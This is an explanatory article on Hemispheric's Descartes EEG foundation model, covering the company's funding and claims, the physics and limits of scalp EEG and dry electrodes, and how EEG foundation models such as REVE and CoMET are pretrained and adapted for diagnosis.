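# Hemispheric's Descartes, a 6-billion-parameter model for reading brain activity from the scalp

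## What Hemispheric announced in July 2026

Hemispheric is a Tel Aviv company that develops AI to interpret brain activity. On 15 July 2026, after more than six years out of public view, it announced $52 million in funding and a model called Descartes. A patient wears a headset for about 15 minutes while doing tasks on a tablet or phone, and Descartes converts the electrical activity the headset picks up into measurements. The company intends doctors to use these measurements to diagnose psychiatric and neurological disorders, choose treatments and follow patients over time.

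The headset uses electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity with electrodes on the scalp. The German psychiatrist Hans Berger made the first human recording in 1924. The Los Angeles Times' *Professionals Unlock Hidden Signals of the Mind with Electroencephalography (EEG)?* explains that the electrodes send nothing into the head and only detect the voltages that arise when huge numbers of nerve cells fire together. Hospitals use EEG routinely, mainly for epilepsy. An ordinary hospital recording takes 20 to 40 minutes with the patient relaxed, so Hemispheric's test is shorter and keeps the patient busier.

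Descartes has 6 billion parameters, a measure of its size. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. A Times of Israel interview in the Australian Jewish News' *Using AI to decode the ‘language’ of the brain* describes them as "variables" that the model takes into account, which wrongly suggests that it checks six billion facts about each brain.

Hemispheric also calls Descartes a foundation model, meaning a model trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, like the large language models behind chatbots. The company trained Descartes on more than 250,000 hours of EEG and behavioural recordings that it collected from over 100,000 people.

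Hagai Lalazar, the chief executive, explains the motivation for the work: "Every major organ in the body has objective tests, except the brain." Taken literally, this is wrong, since EEG already helps neurologists diagnose epilepsy and find signs of a tumour. It is much closer to true for depression or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), which clinicians diagnose from interviews, questionnaires and observed behaviour.

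### The founders and the money

Lalazar is a computational neuroscientist, who studies the brain with mathematical models. Gidi Littwin, the chief technology officer, previously worked on face recognition. He co-founded RealFace, an Israeli start-up that Apple bought in 2017, and is one of the inventors of Face ID, which unlocks an iPhone when it recognises its owner. He then developed deep learning for Apple's Vision Pro headset and left Apple in 2020. The two men had met about a year earlier, when Littwin was already in the process of leaving, according to Iran International, citing an interview in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz. Hemispheric was founded in 2019.

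Littwin's record is good evidence that he can help turn a recognition system into a mass product, but weaker evidence that he can do the same in medicine. Engineers can count Face ID's mistakes because the person holding the phone either is its owner or isn't. A depression score has no such right answer to check against, only a clinician's judgement or the patient's own account.

In July the company had 112 employees in Israel, the United States and Asia. The $52 million it announced is the total it has raised so far. Calcalist's *After six years in stealth, Hemispheric emerges with $52 million* divides this into pre-seed, seed and Series A rounds (the usual names for a start-up's first three financings), the last of which closed earlier in 2026. The Haaretz interview also mentions three rounds.

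Several other reports treated these rounds as one. Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, reported that the company had completed a $52 million financing round. TNW's *A Face ID pioneer raised $52M to read the brain* also describes a single round, as does the trade journalist Fred Pennic (2026) in *Hemispheric Emerges from Stealth with $52M Capitalization to Launch Descartes Brain-Decoding Model*, which names Hanaco Ventures and OneMind/Awareness Capital as its co-leaders. The mistake is easy to make because the company seems to have used the phrase "early-stage funding", which could mean one round or several. If the $52 million came in over the company's whole life, part of it has presumably already been spent on six years of laboratories, staff and paid volunteers, leaving less than $52 million for clinical trials. None of these reports gives the size of the individual rounds.

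The investors are mostly venture funds: Hanaco, Arkin Capital, OurCrowd, Artofin VC and OneMind/Awareness Capital. Protocol Labs and the private-equity firm L Catterton also invested. The individual investors include Howard Morgan, Naomi Azrieli, Yasmin Lukatz and Scott Belsky, who founded the design platform Behance. Hemispheric plans to use the money to expand its partners' use of Descartes, collect more data, carry out regulatory work and enlarge its American operation.

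### What the patient does and what the doctor receives

The headset looks somewhat like a bicycle helmet. Its electrodes are dry, so they don't need the conductive gel that hospital technicians normally apply to the scalp. Dry electrodes are quicker to fit but usually give a noisier signal. The patient doesn't need surgery or an injection. For 15 minutes, the patient plays what Littwin calls "essentially neuroscience experiments", reworked as games on a tablet or phone. Littwin argues that varied tasks expose more of the brain's functions to the model.

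The volunteers whose recordings trained Descartes seem to have done more than this. ynet's *תכירו* (2026), a Hebrew interview with both founders from August (the title means "Meet"), describes people coming to the company's Tel Aviv building, putting on a helmet of sensors and following instructions on a screen in a quiet room for about an hour. The Haaretz account says the volunteers' test takes 15 minutes, so practice may have varied between sites or over the years. It also says the company hopes that patients in a doctor's office will one day need only five to ten minutes. A shorter recording is easier on everybody but provides less signal for separating brain activity from noise.

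Lalazar told ynet that the final output is a report like the one that follows a blood test. He conceded that doctors do not yet know how to interpret its numbers and said the company will train them.

The July announcement named six targets: PTSD, mild traumatic brain injury (mTBI, or concussion), depression, anxiety, schizophrenia and Alzheimer's disease. By August, the list in ynet was about twice as long and included Parkinson's disease, obsessive-compulsive disorder, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, tinnitus, sleep disorders and early signs of cognitive decline. The newspaper presented the system as already able to diagnose all of these conditions and grade their severity.

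Lalazar more carefully separates what Hemispheric has built from what it plans. He told Calcalist that the company has built tools for PTSD that can help measure the disorder's severity and "eventually" identify the most suitable treatment. He called dividing a disease into biological subtypes "the next step", and in August he told ynet that the company was still defining new PTSD subtypes. Pennic's article describes the headset as already identifying subtypes in minutes, and adds that Descartes finds markers of disease long before symptoms appear. Where the accounts differ, Lalazar's is the better guide to what exists. By his account, Hemispheric has a severity measure for PTSD, whose accuracy is unstated, and the rest is planned.

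HLTH's *Hemispheric Launches Descartes NeuroAI Platform Following $52 Million Funding Round* (2026), which keeps close to the company's wording, gives no error rate for any condition and no comparison with a clinician's diagnosis. Calcalist's longer report gives neither. Nirit Lev, head of neurology at Meir Medical Centre in Kfar Saba, told The Times of Israel that the company was at an early phase despite its big numbers. She wanted to see results across ages, cultures, sexes and minorities, and evidence that the platform can tell healthy people from ill ones.

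### Who pays for it

"We do not sell data," Lalazar told Calcalist. Customers pay to use a model that Hemispheric has trained on the data, and the company expects others to build brain-health products on it. Large AI laboratories sell access to language models in a similar way. This approach also keeps the recordings inside the company, and they are the part that a competitor would find hardest to reproduce.

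According to the Haaretz interview, Hemispheric already makes its technology available to drug companies for research, but doctors' offices can't use it until regulators approve it. Drug companies have reason to be interested because an antidepressant trial enrols people who share a diagnosis but may have little else in common. A drug that works well for a third of them can look mediocre on average. If an EEG profile could identify that third beforehand, the company could run a smaller trial with a clearer result. Lalazar described the same prospect to ynet, saying Hemispheric will be able to know that patients with one type of depression respond better to a particular dose than patients with another.

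He would not yet name most of the partners. He described them as drug companies, makers of non-invasive devices for treating brain disorders, and organisations in the United States and Israel that rehabilitate former soldiers. He also said that the company was in contact with the American Psychiatric Association, but the interview gives no details of that contact. Hemispheric has shown Descartes to the leadership of the US Food and Drug Administration's device centre and wants approvals in the United States and Europe.

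### Two traces of military interest

The July coverage mentions "government agencies" without naming them, but public records narrow it down a little. The first is the company's entry, *HEMISPHERIC AI, Ltd*, in the register of the Israel Innovation Authority, a state agency that funds industrial research. The entry lists two awards from 2026, both under the heading "applied research in industry – dual R&D".

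The fund's rules, the Israel Innovation Authority's *מסלול הטבה מס' 5* (2018) ("Benefit Track No. 5"), define "dual" research and development as work that meets an operational security need and also has real potential in the civilian market. The Authority runs the fund with the defence ministry's research directorate, known as DDR&D or, in Hebrew, MAFAT. DDR&D's *Meimad Program* lists the finance ministry as a third partner.

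The terms are in the Israel Innovation Authority's *Applied Research in Academia & Industry in Collaboration with DDR&D (MAFAT)*. The state pays 60% of an approved research budget, up to 15 million shekels (roughly $5 million) a year per company, and collects royalties in return. To qualify, a company must have raised more than 50 million shekels or have annual sales above 30 million.

The scheme also funds only projects between levels 2 and 5 on the nine-level scale of technology readiness. Level 2 is a formulated idea, and level 5 is a technology that its developers have validated in a relevant environment. A working prototype in operational use comes only at level 7. Research that has already reached product development is ineligible, and assessors give higher marks to proposals that rely on technology outside the company's existing product development. The two awards therefore suggest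 that the Israeli defence establishment sees a possible use for Hemispheric's research, but they are not an endorsement of the 15-minute test and may well concern something else. The register lists neither the subject of the projects nor the amounts.

The other trace, an American one, is *Hemispheric*, the company's member page on the website of the Medical Technology Enterprise Consortium (MTEC). MTEC is a non-profit through which the US Army's medical research command funds work by companies and universities. Members can compete for that funding but receive no money just for joining. On the page, Hemispheric describes its field as precision brain health and the discovery of drugs and devices for the central nervous system, and doesn't mention soldiers. But the first two conditions on the company's list of targets, PTSD and concussion, are among the most common invisible injuries of military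 service. Together with Lalazar's mention of veterans' organisations, this suggests that Hemispheric counts armed forces and organisations that care for veterans among its intended customers.

### The claims to test

Calcalist reports that the company calls Descartes the first "frontier" model built to decode non-invasive brain activity, and Ynetnews' *The Israeli startup that cracked the brain’s code with AI* describes it as the first "large-scale" one. Neither word has a fixed threshold, and other companies are working on the same idea. Neumarker (2026), a California firm, announced in October that it would apply its own "large-scale EEG foundation model" to autism. MIT News' *Beacon Biosignals is mapping the brain during sleep* describes a model for brain disorders that draws on recordings from people asleep at home.

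That depends on seven other claims, which come from the founders or from the coverage of the launch:

- A dry headset on the scalp picks up enough of the brain's activity to measure how well the brain is functioning.
- A single foundation model can serve many different disorders.
- Brain decoding improves with more data and larger models in the way that language models did.
- With enough data, the differences between one person's signals and another's become something that a model can handle, so the test works on people it has never seen.
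- The result is an objective test for conditions that doctors now judge by interview and questionnaire.
- A patient's brain profile allows a clinician to predict which treatment will work.
- The test can win approval and become as routine in primary care as a blood draw.

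## What a scalp recording can and cannot read

The launch coverage describes Descartes as a model that "decodes" the brain. That can mean at least four things: working out the content of a thought, detecting a passing state such as drowsiness, measuring a stable trait, or recognising a disease.

EEG can read only a little of what a person is thinking. Pan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Benchmarking of a Dry Electrode EEG Prototype*, asked 19 students to imagine grasping something with their left or right hand. A computer program trained on the recordings picked the correct hand about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The program only had to distinguish between two thoughts, both chosen by the experimenters.

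Passing states are much easier to read. The alpha rhythm, which runs at about ten cycles per second, grows stronger when people close their eyes and fades as they fall asleep. These changes are large enough to see in an ordinary recording.

A trait is something about a person's brain that lasts from one week to the next. In *Temporal Stability of Neural Markers of Motivated and Voluntary Attention*, Schupp, Flösch and colleagues (2025) showed 17 healthy young adults erotic and gory photographs, each kind mixed with tamer ones, twice, a week apart. About a quarter of a second after a picture appeared, the voltage at the back of the head was more negative for the erotic and gory pictures than for the tamer ones. The size of this difference varied between people but changed little within each person. Its intraclass correlation, a score that is 1 when repeat measurements agree perfectly and near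 0 when they are unrelated, was above 0.9. A slower response over the top of the head was less stable, scoring between 0.6 and 0.73 with wide margins of error.

To recognise a disease, researchers must also show that the trait differs enough between ill and healthy people to be useful for a single patient. An unusual response to photographs could come from an illness, from temperament or from the way a person's cortex folds.

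Hemispheric intends Descartes to detect traits and diseases. Littwin told the Australian Jewish News that the model is good at finding "the unique kind of personal profile of your brain". Globes' *NeuroAI diagnostic co Hemispheric raises $52m* reports that its planned uses include identifying diseases early and telling disorders apart. Neither requires knowing what the patient is thinking. Littwin's LinkedIn profile, quoted in The Jewish Chronicle's *Israeli start up develops ‘brain-decoding’ AI in hopes of treating Alzheimer’s disease*, mentions the wider ambitions of "decoding and enhancing cognition, and interfacing with the human brain", but the 15-minute test isn't meant for those.

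Traits are easier to read than thoughts in one respect. A trait lasts the whole session, so the model can pool 15 minutes of evidence, while a thought may be gone in a second. But Pan's team could check every one of the program's answers, which nobody can do for depression. Passing states also complicate the reading of traits. A patient who slept badly will produce a drowsy recording, which the model must not mistake for a sign of illness.

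### From nerve cells to microvolts

Nerve cells signal with brief electrical pulses, but these contribute little to EEG. Each pulse lasts about 0.3 milliseconds, according to *Review on solving the forward problem in EEG source analysis*, so the pulses of neighbouring cells rarely coincide. Most of the EEG comes from slower voltage changes in the cells that receive the pulses. At the junction between two cells, a chemical signal lets positive ions flow into the receiving cell. The resulting voltage change is smaller than the pulse but lasts 10 to 20 milliseconds, long enough for the changes in many neighbouring cells to overlap and add up.

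Current enters the receiving cell at one end and leaves it further along, which makes the cell a tiny dipole, with a negative end and a positive end like a battery. Pyramidal cells in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, matter most for EEG. They stand side by side at right angles to the cortex's surface, so their dipoles point the same way and reinforce one another, whereas dipoles pointing in random directions would cancel out.

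A scalp signal needs many of these cells. *Inferring neural sources from electroencephalography* puts the strength of one pyramidal cell's response at about 20 femtoampere-metres and that of a response visible on the scalp at about 10 nanoampere-metres. A visible response would therefore take about 500,000 cells acting in perfect unison, and the true number is higher because real cells are never perfectly synchronized. *Concurrent fNIRS and EEG for Brain Function Investigation* gives a lower figure of tens of thousands.

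The current then passes through the fluid around the brain, then the skull, then the scalp. In the standard head model in *Computing extracellular electric potentials from neuronal simulations* (2020), the fluid conducts five times better than brain tissue, and the skull conducts 20 times worse. Much of the current therefore spreads sideways under the skull, and a sharp pattern on the cortex becomes a broad, blurred one at the scalp, with an amplitude of a few microvolts (millionths of a volt).

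Surgeons sometimes place electrodes inside the skulls of people with severe epilepsy, which lets researchers compare recordings from inside the skull with recordings from the scalp. *Simultaneous invasive and non-invasive recordings in humans* (Pigorini, Avanzini and colleagues, 2024) reviews such comparisons. In one, scalp electrodes picked up 90% of the epileptic discharges that covered more than 10 square centimetres of cortex, but only 10% of smaller ones and none below 6 square centimetres. A later simulation suggested that the sheets of electrodes on the brain had blocked part of the signal, and it lowered the estimated threshold for detection to between 4 and 8 square centimetres. Even 4 square centimetres is about the size of a small postage stamp, and epileptic discharges are unusually strong.

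A scalp recording preserves the timing of brain activity much better than its location. The voltages reach the scalp almost instantly, so EEG can follow changes in the brain from one millisecond to the next. Functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, is far slower.

### Why many brains fit one recording

If researchers know which currents are flowing in the brain, they can calculate the voltages on the scalp. This is the forward problem. *From EEG Source Localization to Brain Network Analysis* writes it as

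V = LJ + ε

where V is the set of voltages at the electrodes, J the currents in the brain, L a table of how strongly each current affects each electrode, and ε noise and errors in the model. Someone with an EEG recording faces the reverse task, called the inverse problem: V is known and J is not.

Suppose, for example, that there are only two sources and one electrode, which picks up the first source twice as strongly as the second, so that V = 2J₁ + J₂. If the electrode measures 10, the sources could be 5 and 0, 0 and 10, 3 and 4, or any of infinitely many other pairs. If the first source rises by 1 while the second falls by 2, the measurement does not change.

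A real headset has more electrodes, but the brain has vastly more possible sources. Adding electrodes reduces the ambiguity but can't remove it because, as *Good practice for conducting and reporting MEG research* explains, some combinations of currents produce no signal at any sensor, however many sensors there are. Nearby sources also merge in the recording. Electrodes sit about 1.5 cm from the cortex, according to *The Application of Electro- and Magneto-Encephalography in Tinnitus Research*, and at that distance two parallel dipoles half a centimetre apart can look like one.

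To get a single answer, researchers add assumptions, for instance that the total current is as small as the recording allows. They can also make L more accurate by modeling the patient's own head from an MRI scan, a method described in *Exploring Brain Networks Using Noninvasive Electrophysiological Measurements* (2026). Hemispheric's test uses a headset and tablet and doesn't seem to include a scan.

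Descartes may not need to solve the inverse problem. If a pattern on the scalp reliably appears in people with PTSD and not in others, a doctor can use it without knowing where in the brain it starts, though the result will be harder to explain. But if two different brain conditions produce the same pattern on the scalp, no model, however large, can tell them apart from the EEG alone; the most it can do is choose the more likely one.

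### The amygdala and other deep structures

This matters for psychiatry because some of the structures psychiatrists are most interested in are far from the scalp. The amygdala, deep in the temporal lobe, helps regulate emotion, and the neighbouring hippocampus is central to memory. *Deep brain activities can be detected with magnetoencephalography* gives two reasons why both are hard to record from outside the head: their depth and their "closed field". In a closed field, cells point in many directions, so their dipoles cancel out before the signal leaves the structure.

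In uniform tissue, the voltage from a dipole of strength Q is proportional to Q cos θ / r², where r is the distance to the electrode and θ is the angle between the dipole and the line to the electrode. A source 6 cm away is four times as far as one 1.5 cm away, so at the same strength and angle its signal is 16 times weaker, before any loss from the skull or a closed field.

Pigorini's review describes a seizure confined to the hippocampus that reached 1,500 to 2,000 microvolts at electrodes inside the brain. The signal on the scalp was about 100 times smaller, or 15 to 20 microvolts. That seizure was exceptionally strong and synchronised, and the everyday activity of a healthy or anxious amygdala would be much weaker. In another comparison of 172 seizures, the scalp EEG showed only a third of those that caused no symptoms or left the patient fully aware.

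However, scalp recordings can pick up some deep activity. *Subcortical electrophysiological activity is detectable with high-density EEG source imaging* reports detecting it with caps that carry many more electrodes than usual. *Extracting seizure onset from surface EEG with independent component analysis* accepts such findings but found that the visibility of seizures still depended strongly on their depth. *Altered directed functional connectivity of the right amygdala in depression* used source imaging and reports that the right amygdala had an unusually strong influence on other regions in depressed patients. It used a generic head model and notes that the result needs checking with electrodes inside the brain.

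Machine learning gives Hemispheric a better argument. Pigorini and colleagues describe a program that recognised scalp recordings made during epileptic discharges in the hippocampus more often than expert readers did. The study couldn't rule out that the discharges had also spread to other regions. But for a diagnostic test, it hardly matters whether the program detects the hippocampus itself or its effect on the cortex. The amygdala is also connected to the cortex, so Descartes might be able to infer a disturbed amygdala from cortical activity. Someone would have to test this for each disorder.

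### Muscles, eyes and dry electrodes

Electrodes also pick up voltages that don't come from the brain. The eyes carry an electric charge, so blinks and glances produce large voltage swings, and the muscles of the jaw, forehead and neck add noise. A patient playing games on a tablet will blink and glance often. Software can remove part of this interference, but what remains can mislead a diagnostic model. If anxious people clench their jaws more, a model could learn to recognise anxiety, perhaps accurately, from muscle tension rather than brain activity.

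Movement interferes more with dry electrodes because they have no gel to keep the contact steady. *Neonatal Electroencephalogram Recording with a Dry Electrode Cap* describes a test on an artificial head that moved as if breathing. The movement produced 576 microvolts of interference in a dry cap and 228 in a gel cap.

The best recent comparison on people comes from the drug company Roche, a likely user of such headsets rather than a maker. Paillard, Bomatter and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the utility of dry-electrode electroencephalography for clinical trials*, tested three dry headsets and a standard gel cap on 32 healthy volunteers, with a repeat session a week later. Technicians timed the work and the volunteers rated their comfort:

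| Headset | Set-up (minutes) | Clean-up (minutes) | Comfort (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gel cap | 23.6 | 16.6 | 8.2 |
| DSI-24 (dry) | 11.0 | 3.6 | 7.9 |
| Quick-20r (dry) | 17.4 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| zEEG (dry) | 15.5 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

The gel cap took longer to set up partly because it had 11 extra electrodes, but even the dry headsets took 11 to 17 minutes to fit. Unless Hemispheric's headset is much quicker to fit, a 15-minute test would occupy a clinic for about half an hour.

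Signal quality depended on the frequency. Between 6 and 12.5 cycles per second, a range that includes the alpha rhythm, recordings from the dry headsets agreed well with those from the gel cap. Below 6 cycles per second, they agreed poorly with the gel cap recordings, and repeat recordings with the same dry headset a week later did not match the first ones. The dry headsets also largely missed the sustained activity at 50 to 75 cycles per second that the gel cap recorded while volunteers watched a moving pattern.

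The weakness at low frequencies matters for Hemispheric because Alzheimer's disease, one of its six original targets, tends to slow the brain's rhythms. Paillard and colleagues warn that current dry headsets may struggle with the slow changes typical of neurodegenerative disease. Their test conditions were also easier than those in a doctor's office. The volunteers were 18 to 45 years old, had no history of neurological or psychiatric disorders, and had agreed to avoid alcohol and caffeine for 48 hours. The study excluded people whose hairstyles didn't suit the equipment.

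Pan and colleagues got a more favourable result with a dry headset they designed themselves. They recorded from dry and wet electrodes at the same time, which rules out differences caused by tiredness or practice, and found no significant difference in any frequency band. Accuracy at identifying which hand people imagined moving was 72% with the dry electrodes and 71% with the wet ones. But the study tested an eight-electrode headset on only 19 students, all sitting still, and one author works for a neurotechnology company. With so few people, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two systems are equally good. Dry electrodes can work well for some signals, but neither study included Hemispheric's headset, so the company needs to show which signals its own headset can measure.

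### Why the patient plays games

In Paillard's results, the dry headsets captured a slow response called the P300 about as well as the gel cap did, although they were unreliable for slow activity. The P300 is a rise in voltage about 300 milliseconds after a person notices something rare that they are watching or listening for. The volunteers counted occasional high tones in a stream of low ones, and each high tone produced a P300 of about 5.5 microvolts in the gel recordings.

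The dry headsets did better here partly because the researchers knew when each tone had sounded. They could take the stretch of recording just after each rare tone, line the stretches up and average them, which keeps the response common to all of them and shrinks random noise. The main reason for giving patients tasks is that a task produces the same response again and again, at known times.

Suppose each piece contains the same response, s, plus random noise of typical size σ. Adding N pieces gives a total response of N × s, but the noise grows only to √N × σ because its positive and negative values partly cancel. Dividing by N leaves the full response, s, with noise of σ/√N.

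If a response is 5 microvolts and the noise is 20 microvolts, the noise in a single piece is four times as large as the response. After 64 repetitions, the noise falls to 20/8 = 2.5 microvolts, and the response is twice as large as the noise. Doubling that ratio takes four times as many repetitions. The last two columns below show how long the repetitions would take at the pace of Paillard's tone test, with about five rare tones a minute, and Schupp's picture test, with a new picture about every 1.1 seconds.

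| Repetitions | Noise left (microvolts) | Response divided by noise | Time with rare tones | Time with pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.25 | 12 seconds | 1 second |
| 16 | 5 | 1 | 3 minutes | 18 seconds |
| 64 | 2.5 | 2 | 13 minutes | 73 seconds |
| 256 | 1.25 | 4 | 51 minutes | 5 minutes |

A deep source that reached the scalp at only 1 microvolt would need 1,600 repetitions for a ratio of 2.

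Hemispheric's 15 minutes must cover several tasks. The number of tasks isn't public, but Pennic writes that the company's recordings cover cognitive, emotional and perceptual activity, so three is a reasonable guess. Each task would then get five minutes, minus the time for instructions.

Five minutes of the tone test gives 25 rare tones, which leaves 4 microvolts of noise and a signal-to-noise ratio of only 1.25. Paillard's volunteers each heard 25 to 35 rare tones, and the size and timing of their P300s showed mostly moderate to poor reliability with both the gel cap and the dry ones. Five minutes of the picture test gives about 260 pictures, half strong and half tame. Schupp's team, whose sessions lasted about two hours, discarded about 16% of their trials because of errors and interference. The same loss here would leave about 110 pictures of each kind. The team found that the emotional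 responses stayed consistent with 200 or 300 trials of each kind, but that all the responses became much less consistent with 100.

Averaging also doesn't remove noise that isn't random. *Intraoperative somatosensory evoked potential (SEP) monitoring*, a professional guidance paper, makes this point about equipment in operating theatres. In a tablet game, a patient who glances at a target and taps it makes the same movements at the same point each time, so averaging preserves the signals from those movements along with the brain's response. Repetition can also weaken the response as people get used to the pictures.

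Descartes can use more than simple averages. It can combine electrodes and use continuous rhythms such as alpha, which need no repeated events and which Paillard's dry headsets measured reliably in five minutes of rest. It may also have learned from other people what a P300 looks like, and so need fewer examples from a new patient. In Paillard's study, even a simple program could partly tell rare tones from common ones using single responses. Lalazar told the Australian Jewish News that other companies have mainly tried to build better sensors, while Hemispheric's breakthrough is its model and its data.

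The company could check how much its model gets from one session by testing the same people twice, a week apart, and reporting how well their results agree. This would be especially useful if the company shortens the test to five to ten minutes, as it hopes to. A ten-minute test split three ways has time for about 16 rare tones, and the average response to them would contain about as much noise as signal. A five-minute test has time for only about eight.

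## How a foundation model for EEG works

Hemispheric hasn't explained how Descartes turns 15 minutes of voltages into measurements, but university teams have published several EEG foundation models in full. One of the largest is REVE (El Ouahidi, Lys and colleagues, 2025), which a French and Canadian team presented at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The team pretrained the model to fill in missing pieces of 61,415 hours of EEG from 24,274 people, without using any diagnoses. They then adapted it to ten tasks, such as spotting abnormal hospital recordings, using examples that people had labelled.

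Pretraining comes first because labels are scarce. The depression dataset among REVE's ten tasks, for example, covers only 64 people. A model that has already learned the general features of EEG from a large collection has less to learn from a small labeled dataset.

### Cutting the recording into patches

REVE's recordings came from 92 datasets, which used 396 different electrode names in total. Clinical recordings made up 82% of the hours, and the rest came from psychology and brain-computer-interface experiments.

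REVE's team cleaned the recordings only lightly. It converted all of them to 200 readings per second, kept frequencies between 0.5 and 99.5 cycles per second, and rescaled the voltages to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (typical spread) of 1. It capped only readings beyond 15 standard deviations, so most blinks and muscle noise stayed in. CBraMod, an earlier model, was trained on about 9,000 hours of recordings, with signals above 100 microvolts excluded. REVE's team chose more data over cleaner data, and lists removing poor recordings as a next step.

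REVE works on ten seconds at a time. It cuts each electrode's signal into one-second patches, with a new patch starting every 0.9 seconds so that neighbours overlap slightly. Ten seconds give 11 patches per electrode, or 209 for a cap with 19 electrodes. Each patch contains 200 readings, which the model converts into a list of 512 numbers by taking weighted sums. (The figure of 512 is for REVE-Base, the middle of three sizes, with 69 million parameters.)

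The model also needs the location and time of each patch's recording. REVE represents these with four coordinates, three for the electrode's position on the head and one for time. It feeds them into sine and cosine waves, using four frequencies for each coordinate. There are 4⁴ = 256 combinations of frequencies, each with a sine and a cosine, which gives 512 numbers. REVE adds these to the patch's own 512 numbers. Because REVE uses coordinates instead of a fixed list of electrodes, it can accept a headset whose layout wasn't in its training data. During training, the team randomly shifted the electrode positions by a few millimetres to imitate different head sizes and badly placed caps.

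### Hiding patches and restoring them

REVE's pretraining hides 55% of the patches and trains the model to restore them from the other 45%. It hides them in blocks, each made up of patches within 3 centimetres and 3 seconds of a chosen one, because a short gap at one electrode would be easy to fill from the signal just before and after it.

The visible patches go through a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. In each of its 22 layers, the transformer updates every patch's 512 numbers using information from the other patches, and it learns how much weight to give each of them. This part of the model is the encoder. A smaller transformer, the decoder, then receives the encoder's output along with placeholders that mark the positions of the hidden patches, and predicts the missing readings. The model's error, or loss, is

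L = (1/|M|) × Σ ‖P̂ᵢ − Pᵢ‖₁, summed over every hidden patch i in M

where M is the set of hidden patches, |M| is how many there are, Pᵢ is the real signal in patch i and P̂ᵢ is the prediction. The symbol ‖ ‖₁ means the sum of the differences between the two, ignoring minus signs.

Suppose four electrodes record for five seconds. Ignoring the overlap, this gives 20 patches, of which the model hides 11:

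| Electrode | Second 1 | Second 2 | Second 3 | Second 4 | Second 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front left | visible | hidden | hidden | hidden | visible |
| Front right | visible | hidden | hidden | hidden | visible |
| Back left | hidden | hidden | hidden | visible | visible |
| Back right | visible | visible | visible | hidden | hidden |

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose each patch has only four readings. In one hidden patch they are 0.5, 1.0, 0.2 and −0.6, and the model predicts 0.4, 0.7, 0.2 and −0.2. The errors are 0.1, 0.3, 0 and 0.4, which add up to 0.8. If the errors in the other ten hidden patches add up to 12.4, the loss is (0.8 + 12.4)/11 = 1.2. The training program then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this with new recordings and new hidden patches.

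Many models square the errors instead, but REVE avoids this because EEG contains sudden large spikes. Under REVE's formula, an error of 4 from a loose electrode would count five times as much as the whole patch above. With squared errors it would count about 60 times as much, and training would concentrate on spikes.

REVE also learns to reconstruct the hidden patches from a single summary of the whole sample, a task given a tenth of the weight of the main one. The summary is useful after pretraining, when the team discards the decoder and keeps the encoder. *Spectral Considerations on Unsupervised Time-domain EEG Representation Learning with Deep Networks* (2026) used REVE to condense two seconds of data from 19 electrodes, or 7,600 readings, into 512 numbers.

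### What filling gaps can teach

Hemispheric's founders compare Descartes to a language model. A language model also learns by predicting what is missing, and to complete "the capital of France is ___" it needs to have learned that the capital is Paris. Knowledge also helps to fill some gaps in EEG. For example, to predict a hidden second of signal from the back of the head, it helps to know that the person's eyes are closed, that the alpha rhythm is therefore likely to be strong, and how that rhythm usually spreads between electrodes.

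The model gains much less from filling other gaps. If noise is random and centred on zero, the prediction with the smallest expected error is zero, so the model can't reduce its loss by learning from it. Interference that follows a pattern can be predicted, however. A blink produces a large voltage at several electrodes on the forehead, and a model given the signal from one can reduce its loss considerably by predicting the others. Pretraining therefore rewards the model for learning whatever is large and predictable, whether or not it comes from the brain. Learning to recognise blinks may help the model ignore them later, but a low loss doesn't prove that it has learned about the brain.

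*CoMET* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes another shortcut. Current spreads on its way to the scalp, so electrodes less than 10 centimetres apart record very similar signals at almost every frequency. A model can therefore restore a hidden patch largely by copying the signal from a nearby electrode, without learning the wider patterns that distinguish one brain state from another.

REVE's blocks probably prevent only some of this copying. Recordings with fewer than 30 electrodes make up 83% of its training hours, and neighbouring electrodes on a standard 19-electrode cap are roughly 6 centimetres apart. A block with a radius of 3 centimetres would cover a single electrode and could leave the ones around it visible. *NeurIPT* instead selects which patches to hide by the strength of the signal.

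CoMET, a model with 151 million parameters, adds a contrastive objective, which trains a model to recognise that two altered versions of a recording belong together. At each moment, CoMET restores hidden patches from half of the electrodes. The other half supply a second version of the same recording, which the program slows to half speed and trims. The model summarises each version as a list of numbers and calculates their similarity, ρ, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The contrastive loss is

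L = −log [ exp(ρ⁺/τ) / (exp(ρ⁺/τ) + Σ exp(ρ⁻/τ)) ]

where ρ⁺ is the similarity between the two versions of one recording, each ρ⁻ is the similarity to a different recording, and τ sets how strictly the formula treats near misses. Suppose τ is 0.2, the matching pair scores 0.8, and two other recordings score 0.2 and 0. The fraction is 54.6/(54.6 + 2.7 + 1) = 0.94, and the loss is only 0.07. If all three scored the same, the fraction would be one third and the loss 1.1.

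Copying a neighbour doesn't help a contrastive model, because it has to summarise the whole recording, but it can take other shortcuts. Most of the other recordings in a batch come from other people, so the model can find the matching pair by recognising the person, the shape of the skull or the fit of the cap. CoMET's half-speed versions might also teach it to treat fast and slow rhythms as equivalent, which would make the slowed rhythms of Alzheimer's disease harder to detect.

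Li and colleagues tested CoMET on ten datasets and report better results than four earlier models. On a task with four imagined movements, its balanced accuracy was 63%, compared with 56% for CBraMod, the best of the four. (Balanced accuracy is the share of correct answers in each category, averaged over the categories, so guessing would score 25%.)

### From a pretrained model to a diagnosis

A pretrained encoder turns an EEG recording into a list of numbers, but it doesn't diagnose illness. Somebody must still use recordings from patients with known diagnoses to find out which numbers go with which illness.

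A linear probe is the simplest way to do this. Researchers freeze the encoder and train only a weighted sum of its outputs:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₅₁₂z₅₁₂ + b

Here the z values are the encoder's outputs, and training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b. A positive score could mean "abnormal" and a negative one "normal". Because the formula is so simple, a good result shows that the encoder had already separated the two groups. Fine-tuning adjusts the encoder too. REVE's team trains the probe first and then unfreezes the encoder.

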